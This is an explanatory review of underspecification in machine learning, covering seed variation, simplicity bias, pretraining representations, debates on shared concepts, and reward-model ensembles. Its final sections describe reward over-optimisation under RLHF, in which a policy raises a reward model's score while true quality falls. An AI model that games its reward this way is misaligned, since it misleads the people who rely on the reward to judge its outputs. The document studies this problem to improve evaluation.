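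They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. To imitate separate training runs with less computation, they made 80 copies of a model, reset the last layers of each to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they never produced an answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 copies scored about 25% or higher, and copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model did so with only 10%. More data helped here because the added questions demonstrated the missing skill, unlike the extra burglars and couriers in the intrusion example.

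The clearest recent example is a speech recognition study, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026). The researchers adapted a 2-billion-parameter speech model to 460 hours of recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English, six times, each with a different random seed. The runs' word error rates, roughly the percentage of words that the model gets wrong, differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection with many more accents and recording conditions. The run with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. Every run started from the same weights, so the initial weights did not cause the variation. A check with four seeds suggested that most of it did not come from dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, either. The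 order of the data is the most likely source, but the researchers did not control all the randomness in the hardware.

With an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, results across three seeds spanned 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three seeds are enough to show that the effect persists at the larger size, but not how quickly it shrinks. Expanding the adaptation data to 960 hours, including more difficult speech, greatly reduced the seed's influence on most measures of unequal treatment between groups of speakers. But when the researchers increased only the clean speech, from 100 to 460 hours, the variation between seeds on their main measure grew by 37%.

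Fine-tuning can also change a model's safety by different amounts in different runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning models on the same data with five seeds each. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Every run was more harmful than the original model. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes a wider divergence among 278 pretraining runs with similar final losses. Developers can run the same kind of check on reward models, which learn from human judgments to score an AI system's outputs.

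Other recent results are mostly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three pretraining runs of a 3-billion-parameter model whose average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The baseline's score on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points, enough to change whether the method under study appeared to help or hurt. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations it was 0.16 or more. Three seeds will often miss a rare outcome, so these studies are better evidence about typical runs than about the range of possible outcomes.

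### Separating real differences from test-set noise

Two runs can have different test scores without differing in quality, because one may get a few more test items right by chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that such chance differences account for most of the variation in scores on ordinary held-out data. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. But when he split the test images in half, the quarter of runs with the best scores on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other.

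To estimate the real differences, let ε_i be the share of runs that misclassify test image i, and let n be the number of images. If errors on different images are independent of each other, the variance of test accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

Any variance beyond this amount is evidence that some runs are really better than others. For CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. The small excess implies true accuracy has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points across runs. Jordan found a similar figure for ImageNet, 0.034.

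Held-out scores for the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of 0.11 points. If Jordan's estimate, which he made with a smaller network, also holds for ResNet-50, most of that spread is noise. Even a perfect relation between true held-out accuracy and accuracy on pixelated images would then appear as a correlation of only about 0.3, which is hard to detect with 50 runs. The underlying abilities may therefore still be related despite the weak correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found, but a developer cannot use held-out scores to pick the copy that is best on pixelated images.

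The spread on the pixelated images is too large to be noise. The test uses altered versions of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If errors are independent, a test of this size produces a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points, far below the observed 2.4. Ginjala and colleagues made a more direct check in speech recognition. When they enlarged their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the uncertainty from the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the variation between seeds hardly changed.

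Jordan notes an exception to his finding when the test data comes from a different distribution than the training data. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on several test sets. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, it was 0.257 percentage points, more than seven times the value for ordinary ImageNet. With that standard deviation, the best and worst of 50 runs will usually differ by more than one point. The effect is real but much smaller than the spread on pixelated images or subject-object swaps.

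His other exception is unstable training. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times on a small data set, true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller version. D'Amour's language experiments used the larger version, so failed runs could have inflated their results. But all 100 pronoun predictors had held-out accuracy within half a point of each other, which rules out failed runs. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller, more stable version.

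### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that held-out accuracy often predicts off-distribution accuracy. When it does, developers have less reason to worry about which near-optimal predictor they choose. The team trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data from its training source against its accuracy on data from a different source. On a suitably stretched scale, the points usually fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 98.4% for models tested on satellite photographs from later years. The relation is far tighter than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues would suggest, because that bound limits only the worst case.

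The correlation is so strong partly because the models range from poor to excellent. A line can explain nearly all the differences between weak and strong models even if equally strong models still differ from each other, and seed experiments measure those remaining differences. For example, if off-distribution accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, a line that explained 99% of the variance would leave a standard deviation of 1 point around it.

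For some changes of data source, accuracy on the new data does not follow a line when plotted against accuracy on the familiar data. One example is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used for tumour detection. Its new images come from a hospital absent from the training data, with different staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. The spread was just as pronounced after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so it also reflects differences between kinds of model. Strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relation between the two accuracies tighter.

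Even a perfect line would predict only how many inputs a model gets right, not which ones. When there are two possible labels, two predictors that each have an error rate e of at most one half can disagree on up to 2e of the inputs. In the earlier example with occupied and empty homes, the crossing rule and the permission rule each had perfect held-out accuracy and a target error of 15%, so they occupy the same point on Miller's plot. Yet they disagree on every radio device, and radio devices make up 30% of the target inputs.

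The ObjectNet results are similar, with accuracy nearly constant across training runs even though the models disagree on half the images. D'Amour and colleagues also derive an extreme case mathematically for a simple network whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. As the network and data set grow, two networks with independently drawn weights approach the same held-out error, but their predictions differ nearly as much as that error allows. A small shift of the inputs, chosen to exploit one network's weights, can triple that network's error and leave the other's almost unchanged. This shift is a worst case, and an ordinary change in the source of the data need not resemble it.

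### Whether larger language models converge

Differences between seeds could also be a weakness of small models that disappears with scale. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If training could match the true probabilities in its source text perfectly, every run would end with the same predictions for that text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested how closely real models approach this, using five of the PolyPythias runs at each size. They compared two runs p and q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

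KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum covers every possible next token s. It is zero when the two runs assign identical probabilities.

For roughly the first 16 training steps, all the runs gave nearly equal probability to every token. They then converged sharply until about step 256 as they learned how common each word is, regardless of context. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though each run was still getting better at predicting the text. After that they slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models hardly reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

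This supports the expectation that scale makes runs more consistent. The 3-billion-parameter results and Zhao's comparison of Qwen models fit this expectation too. But the largest model here had only 410 million parameters, and although runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", they were further apart on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start.

The training and test text both came from the Pile. Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern on a test of grammatical sentences, but their main result is about agreement on familiar text. Runs of the 8-billion-parameter speech model with different seeds scored almost identically on familiar recordings but still varied on unfamiliar ones.

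If larger models also agreed on unfamiliar inputs, they might do so only because they share an inductive bias. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two different rules. Copies of some types consistently learned the same rule, while copies of others split between the two, although the data were equally ambiguous for all six.

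## What decides which extrapolation a network learns

When the labels fit several rules, the rule that a network learns depends on its architecture, its starting weights, its optimiser, how easily it can use each feature, and what it learned in earlier training. Two copies of a network can learn different rules if they start from different random weights, though a preference for easy features tends to make every copy learn the same one.

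### Starting weights and the optimiser

A linear model shows the optimiser's effect most simply. Suppose a model scores an act by adding a weight for each feature present: w₁ for crossing a boundary, w₂ for lack of permission and w₃ for exposing private life. It classifies an act as forbidden if the score is above 0.5. The labelled intrusions have all three features and a target score of 1. The permitted cases have none, so they score 0 whatever the weights are. Any weights that satisfy w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 therefore fit the data.

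Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights in small steps, changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. The three features always have the same value in training, so every step adds the same amount to all three weights, and the differences between them never change. If all the weights start at zero, they end at 1/3 each. This is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit. The resulting model forbids any act with at least two of the features, which includes the radio device but also the invited dinner guest's visit, since both score 2/3.

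If the weights start at 0.4, 0 and 0, training adds 0.2 to each, giving 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The model still fits the training data perfectly, but the device now scores 0.4 and the model permits it. If the developer draws the starting weights from a bell curve centered on zero, about 2% of runs will permit the device when the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 34% will when it is 0.5.

The epidemic model behaves the same way. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues fitted it to early case counts by gradient descent, and the forecast depended on the starting value of D. When they drew the starting values from a different distribution, the distribution of forecasts changed too.

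The optimiser also plays a part in their network with fixed random first-layer weights, where a small shift can triple one copy's error and hardly affect another's. This network, called the random feature model, computes

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx).

W is the matrix of first-layer weights. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and θ contains the output weights, which training adjusts. The true relation between inputs and outputs is linear. When the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, many choices of θ fit every example exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero again finds the one with the smallest norm.

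D'Amour and colleagues produce the shift by adding one constant vector to every test input. The vector is much shorter than a typical input, and they choose its direction using the first-layer weights of the targeted network.

Such a short vector can triple the error because the inputs have many dimensions. In the group's simulations, an input has 80 dimensions and a length of √80, or about 9, but its component in any single direction is usually about 1. A shift of length 2 is therefore small compared with the whole input but large compared with the input's usual component in that direction. Ordinary test inputs vary in all directions, so a weakness in one direction adds little to the average error.

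Gradient descent favoured small output weights in both networks, but their errors differed because their random features differed. In a real network, the first layer also changes during training, which could make copies of the network more alike than these two networks were.

### A preference for easier features

The scale of a feature also affects which extrapolation the model learns. Suppose the linear model receives a crossing as 2 instead of 1, perhaps because its inputs show physical boundaries much more clearly than permission. Starting from zero, gradient descent now gives weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A labelled intrusion still scores 1, but the device scores only 1/3, so the model permits it. All three features still predict the labels perfectly, but the model relies more on crossing because a given change in that weight moves the score twice as far.

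Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a strong preference for simple features in trained networks. They joined a picture of a handwritten digit, zero or one, to a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit and the vehicle always agreed in training, so a network could use either. The networks used the digit, which is the easier of the two. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers randomised the digits but hardly changed when they randomised the vehicles.

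Hermann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, refined this account by separating how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. Their networks sometimes relied on the more available feature even when another one predicted the labels better. In these cases the data favour the right feature but the network's bias outweighs them, so the failure is neither underspecification nor structural mismatch.

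Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a theory in which a simpler but less accurate solution can win. It belongs to singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, and it concerns Bayesian learning, where the learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Let u and v be two solutions with average losses ℓ(u) and ℓ(v), where a lower loss means a better fit. Each solution also has a learning coefficient λ, a measure of complexity that is lower when many nearby settings of the weights do about equally well. After n examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is

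n(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) ln n.

The first term favours accuracy and grows in proportion to n, while the second favours simplicity and grows much more slowly. Suppose u is simpler, with a λ lower by 1, but its loss is higher by 0.001. After 1,000 examples the expression is −1 + 6.9 = 5.9, or odds of roughly 370 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution. The more accurate solution becomes more probable only after about 9,100 examples.

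If both solutions fit equally well, the first term is zero and the simpler solution remains more probable. With the same difference in λ, the odds in its favour are n to 1, so they grow as the developer adds data of the same kind. In the intrusion example, ten times as many examples of burglars and couriers would multiply those odds by ten, although the new examples contain no evidence about which rule the developer meant.

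Developers do not train networks in this Bayesian way, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not find the most probable weights. But they cite several experiments in which the theory was a useful guide to how networks develop. λ also depends on the data distribution, so a rule's simplicity varies with the inputs the network learns it from. A developer can't tell from the formula alone whether "crossing" or "lack of permission" is simpler for a particular network.

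There is evidence that networks learn strong patterns before weak ones. Deep linear networks first learn the directions in which inputs and labels vary together most. Small language models learn which words commonly follow each other before they learn longer patterns. If a strong pattern already accounts for all the labels, little error remains, so training does little to make the network learn a weaker one.

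### What pretraining leaves behind

Most developers today start from a pretrained model, so its earlier training is another source of bias. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park measured how much this matters, using a small artificial world whose true structure they knew. It contains 5,175 cities at their real positions on a flat map. The pretraining text consists of geometric statements, such as the distance between two cities, and identifies each city only by an arbitrary code. A network that predicts this text well has to learn something about where the cities are.

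Yang and Park pretrained a six-layer transformer 278 times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each model on the new task of giving the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions combined cities from both groups, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

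The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Guessing gives 6%, and always answering with the most common angle gives 10%. Yang and Park counted a model as generalising if it scored above 20.5%, and 62 of the 278 did. Pretraining loss was little help in finding the models that generalised well, since only two of the 27 with the lowest losses were among the 15 that scored at least 30%. Accuracy on unmixed questions was also a poor guide. Half the models scored at least 89% on them, including many that failed on mixed questions.

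The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the choice of pretrained model, which accounted for about 74% of the variance when Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each. They also took ten pretraining runs and combined the starting weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights. A good result seems to require a lucky combination of the two, although they pretrained each combination only once.

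Yang and Park attribute the differences to the models' representations, the internal numbers that a network computes for each city. To test this, they fed every city's true coordinates directly into the network's internal layers throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 17%. These networks came from a separate implementation of the artificial world, so their scores can't be compared with those of the 278 models. The networks also kept depending on the supplied coordinates instead of learning their own map, and without the coordinates accuracy fell to chance or below.

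In a second experiment, Yang and Park copied representations between models by training poor models to reproduce a good model's internal state after the fifth layer, first on ordinary pretraining text and then during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same poor models to reproduce the good model's outputs on the pretraining text. Two of the poor models came from the main group, and the third had pretraining text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere.

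| | Poor model A | Poor model B | Model with separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top prediction as the good model, before copying outputs | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Same top prediction, after copying outputs | 83% | 84% | 81% |
| Mixed questions, ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Mixed questions, after copying outputs | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Mixed questions, after copying the representation | 28% | 27% | 32% |

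Copying the good model's outputs made the other models behave more like it on the pretraining text but did not help them generalise later. So two models can agree closely on what they have already learned and still extrapolate differently from the same new examples.

A gap in the pretraining data can be hard to repair later. In the models with separate groups, the pretraining text only weakly constrains how the map of the Americas fits with the map of the other cities, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs passed the threshold. Yang and Park then gave such models the missing statements about cities in both groups after pretraining, but none of the 25 runs that followed passed it either. The networks did not acquire the general rule even after receiving the missing information, although in theory a label that distinguishes two hypotheses eliminates one of them.

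Ordinary fine-tuning partly hides the problem, because it can reshape a poor representation until the model answers familiar, unmixed questions correctly. When Yang and Park limited how fast the representation could change, models with poor representations also did badly on unmixed questions. Accuracy on those questions then ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. A developer might learn something about off-distribution behaviour from familiar data by restricting fine-tuning in this way.

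They repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, the family of language models in the PolyPythias runs. They taught the models the home cities of 400 invented people and the country each city is in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included questions about which country they live in. They then tested the models on that question for the other 160 people, which required combining a person's city with that city's country. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the pretraining seeds of the 160-million-parameter model, and from 30% to 54% for the 410-million-parameter model.

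Copying a deep layer from a strong seed raised the weakest small model from 22% to 40%. As a control, Yang and Park held the weak model close to its own earlier state at the same layer, and it reached 26%. At the larger size, copying clearly beat this control in 22 of 24 deep-layer settings, but it added little at a layer two thirds of the way through the network. Copying outputs brought the models to 92–96% agreement with the strong model, and their test accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

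The main causal evidence comes from a very small network in a world with one correct map. The Pythia results make it less likely that the effect is specific to that world, but nobody has shown it in a large modern model. Copying recovers only part of the potential improvement. Yang and Park also cannot say what makes a representation good. Simple summaries of its geometry hardly correlated with later accuracy. A better indicator was how well a linear formula could predict the answers from the model's internal state before fine-tuning, but it failed to identify most of the good models.

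If the effect extends to prohibitions, two base models with the same benchmark scores could learn different rules from the same examples of burglars and couriers. Those rules would also be harder to check, because privacy has no equivalent of the true coordinates.

### Agreement, shared bias and the human concept

If 50 networks trained on the burglar and courier cases from different seeds all permit the radio device, their agreement is evidence, at most, that they share a bias, and all 50 could still be wrong. Testing whether they have learned the human concept requires comparing their answers with people's judgments on cases where the hypotheses differ.

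A shared bias would be less worrying if it led capable learners towards the concepts that people use. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that different AI models' representations are converging. They survey earlier evidence of this and report that as vision and language models grow, their measures of the distance between items become more alike. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

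One way to measure such convergence uses captioned photographs. For each photograph, a researcher lists the ten others that the vision model represents as most similar to it, and the ten captions that the language model represents as most similar to its caption. The score is the share of photograph-caption pairs that appear on both lists. Other measures, such as CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance, compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

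Some similarity between representations arises by chance, especially when they are large. A researcher can estimate how much by shuffling which photograph goes with which caption and recalculating the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reassesses the evidence after correcting for chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater similarity with scale largely disappears for CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance but remains clear for measures based on nearest neighbours. So the representations of larger models increasingly match in which items they place closest together, but the evidence that their overall arrangements match is much weaker.

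Models that agree on which known cases a new case most resembles could still mislead a developer. The radio device resembles both the surveyor, who stands in the street with an instrument, and the letting agent, who acts without the tenant's permission. If every model represents the device as closest to the surveyor, every model may permit it.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models overwhelming, but doubts that the models alone can explain it. A representation depends on both the model and its input, so a score for the similarity between models' representations also depends on both. A high score on ordinary photographs therefore does not establish that the models would agree about unusual cases.

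Researchers also dispute what the convergence means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share semantic structure but denies that they are approaching a deeper reality. It points out that the argument of Huh and colleagues assumes that events in the world correspond one-to-one with what a sensor records. Under this assumption, data from every kind of sensor would show the same pattern of which events tend to occur together. The intrusion example violates the assumption, because a photograph of the letting agent in the flat can look the same whether or not the tenant agreed to the visit. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that part of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation.

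Models could also converge because they share training data. Current models learn from overlapping collections of text and pictures, nearly all made by people. They may therefore be converging on how people write about privacy, which could differ from what a particular developer meant.

### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more general reason to expect shared concepts. He describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and many kinds of mind converge on approximately the same ones. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates the idea with a mouse running from a cat. The cat's position and direction have effects that the mouse can predict, while the exact movement of each hair does not,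 so nearly any animal or machine that has to predict the cat will keep track of its position and direction.

They break the hypothesis into narrower claims, including that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions and that these abstractions are roughly discrete. For example, one system might track a gear's rotation speed and another its temperature, but few would track an arbitrary weighted sum of the two. If such sums were common, there would be endless slightly different concepts, and two learners could easily end up with different ones.

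*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical condition under which concepts translate between two agents that make the same predictions. A natural latent is a variable with two properties: given its value, the parts of a system carry no further information about each other, and its value can still be worked out when one part is missing. For example, a coin's bias is a natural latent of a long series of tosses. Given the bias, no toss helps to predict another, and an observer who misses some of the tosses can still estimate the bias well. The paper proves that these properties are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent can express its variable in terms of the other's.

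The labelled cases in the intrusion example meet this condition exactly. Let a variable record whether an act has all three features or none. Anyone who knows two of the features can tell the variable's value, and given that value, the features carry no further information about each other. A person and an AI system could both find this variable and translate it perfectly. But the variable is undefined for the radio device, which has only two of the features, because no labelled case has exactly two. Guaranteeing translation on the labelled cases would therefore not determine how either of them extends the concept to the device.

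Broad pretraining exposes an AI system to much more than the labelled cases. Crossing a boundary and acting without permission often occur separately in ordinary life, so the system may well represent them as separate concepts, much as people do. But the labels fit both concepts, so they do not determine which one the prohibition refers to, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

Erik and colleagues describe the evidence from machine learning as mixed. Image networks often develop similar internal circuits, and language models of different sizes develop similar components for continuing repeated patterns. But an early study of several networks found some features that only one of them had. In a 2023 study, networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group learned different representations in different orders, even when the architecture and the order of the training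 data were the same.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth sees about a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, is basically right to reject the hypothesis. If so, Wentworth thinks an AI system might have no faithful way to represent a human instruction, and almost every technical approach to alignment would fail.

The first reply to the post, evidently from Yudkowsky, is only a partial rejection. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects larger differences for concepts about actions, and the largest for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, "easy to understand" might have no counterpart in a system that doesn't experience effort. He considers human values heavily reflective.

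Another commenter replies that a system has to model people's values to predict what they do, so an accurate predictor would represent those values anyway. This is plausible for a concept such as privacy, which affects what people write and do. But the commenter sees little reason to expect the system's own goals to follow from that representation. Yudkowsky similarly doubts that machine learning can reliably direct a system towards a chosen concept, even if the system has it. He suspects that this accounts for most of his disagreement with Wentworth, who answers that he shares the doubt and does not rely on ordinary training for this purpose.

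In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested more directly whether networks separate things the way people do. Two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2, both represented cats as closer to dogs than to cars. This matches the human ordering, but both networks had learned from the same human-labelled images.

For language, Ponde and colleagues used BERT and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. They divided the average distance between sentences from two categories by the average distance within a category, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. Sentences about computer science and sentences from Shakespeare gave ratios of 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.49 in BERT. Tweets that people had labelled as hateful and other tweets gave 1.01 in both. The two models agreed closely, but neither clearly separated the hateful tweets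 from the others.

This is weak evidence that the models lack the concept. The researchers used only 100 sentences per category and averaged each model's final layer over all the words. A model could represent hatefulness along a single direction that has almost no effect on the average distance. The comparison with Shakespeare is also uneven. The Shakespeare sentences differ from the tweets in vocabulary and style as well as topic, while the tweets all came from one collection about the 2020 US election. Trained annotators also often disagree about which messages are hateful, so there may be no single human concept for the models to match.

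## Reward models and harm classifiers trained on the same judgments

Developers already train networks on human judgments of what is good or harmful, then rely on these networks to evaluate unlabelled inputs. A reward model scores an AI system's outputs, usually so that further training can raise the scores. A harm classifier identifies posts or outputs to block. Both learn an evaluative concept from examples, just as a system that learns the prohibition on intrusion does. Researchers have retrained both on fixed sets of labels to measure how much the results vary.

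### Fitting a reward model to preferences

A developer usually collects preference data by showing people a prompt x with two answers and recording which answer they prefer. The reward model r gives each answer a score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

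Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. For any number C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer, r(x, y) + C(x) therefore fits the data exactly as well as r(x, y). Adding C(x) doesn't change the ranking of answers to the same prompt, but a fixed cutoff is unreliable because C(x) can differ between prompts. Suppose people judge forcing a window to be better than breaking down a door. The fitted model scores the window above the door, but the data don't determine whether the window scores above or below a courier's visit to the gate, which answers a different prompt. Preference pairs alone therefore can't establish a score below which every action counts as an intrusion.

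The free constant can also change which answer wins when a developer combines several reward models. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 2. If the developer takes the lower score for each answer, adding 10 to both of the second model's scores makes A win, and subtracting 10 makes B win. Taking the median of several models has the same problem. Taking the mean avoids it, because adding a constant to one model's scores shifts every answer's mean equally.

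*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) removed this freedom by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores. Among reward models that fit the preferences equally well, the penalty favours the one whose scores for each pair add up to zero. The penalty does not determine how the model scores answers unlike those that people compared.

### Twenty-five reward models from one data set

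Eisenstein's group, which included D'Amour and Heller, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Each copy had a different seed, which determined its initial weights and the sample of text it was trained on. For each task, the group then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

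In one task, the models judged summaries of Reddit posts, and in another they judged an assistant's replies in a conversation. In a third, they learned from individually labelled examples to score whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. In every setting, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy across the 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points.

The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers to the same prompt. The table gives average held-out accuracy, with the standard deviation in points, and how often two reward models picked the same answer.

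| Task and model size | Held-out accuracy | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Replies, 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Replies, 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 57.9% | 41.3% |
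| Replies, 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time at every size. They still agreed much more often than random picks, which would match 6.25% of the time.

Different picks would matter little if the top answers were almost equally good, so it helps to compare scores as well. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored the chosen summary 2.21 points above the average for a single random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points, about a quarter below the first model's figure, when scored by models from other runs. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours answers that the scorer overrates. The gain shrinks less among reward models that share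 a pretraining run because they tend to overrate the same answers.

The disagreement grows when a developer optimises a language model against one of the reward models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to raise the expected score of its answers, with a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving far from its starting point. During RLHF on the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and had pairs of reward models rank them. The average rank correlation fell as training went on. It was lowest for reward models from different pretraining runs, and it fell most when λ was small. Differences in how the reward models extrapolate may not explain the whole fall, because an optimised model's samples may also resemble one another more, which would make any ranking of them less stable.

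### Combining five reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates should score lower with the others. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models whose members differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. They combined the scores using the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises answers the members disagree about. They also tried the minimum, which did worse overall.

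To judge the results, they trained a larger T5 reward model on the same preference data. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this evaluator scored the selected answer higher than an ordinary answer from the starting model. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

| Reward used to select the answer | Summaries, best of 64 | Replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
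| Fine-tuning seeds differ: mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning seeds differ: median | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning seeds differ: mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Pretraining seeds differ: mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining seeds differ: median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Pretraining seeds differ: mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

For any given way of combining scores, varying the pretraining seed gave the better ensemble. But for replies, the choice between mean and median mattered more than the type of seed. The mean usually worked best, although the more cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on summaries.

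The advantage of different pretraining seeds follows from how strongly the members' errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If J reward models have errors with the same variance v and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

V = v(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five members lowers the variance by only 16% when their correlation is 0.8, and by 40% when it is 0.5. Adding more members cannot lower it below ρv. Members that share a pretraining run start from the same representation, so their errors are more likely to coincide. In Yang and Park's city experiments, the pretrained model also mattered more than the fine-tuning seed.

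Under RLHF, ensembles reduced but did not stop over-optimisation, in which the reward used for training rises while an outside measure of quality falls. On the summary task with the smallest reward models, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the evaluator's average score from −0.40 to −1.78 when a single model supplied the reward, and from −0.37 to −0.82 when the reward was the mean of five models from different pretraining runs. At 3 billion parameters and λ = 0.01, both types of ensemble clearly beat the single model and scored almost the same.

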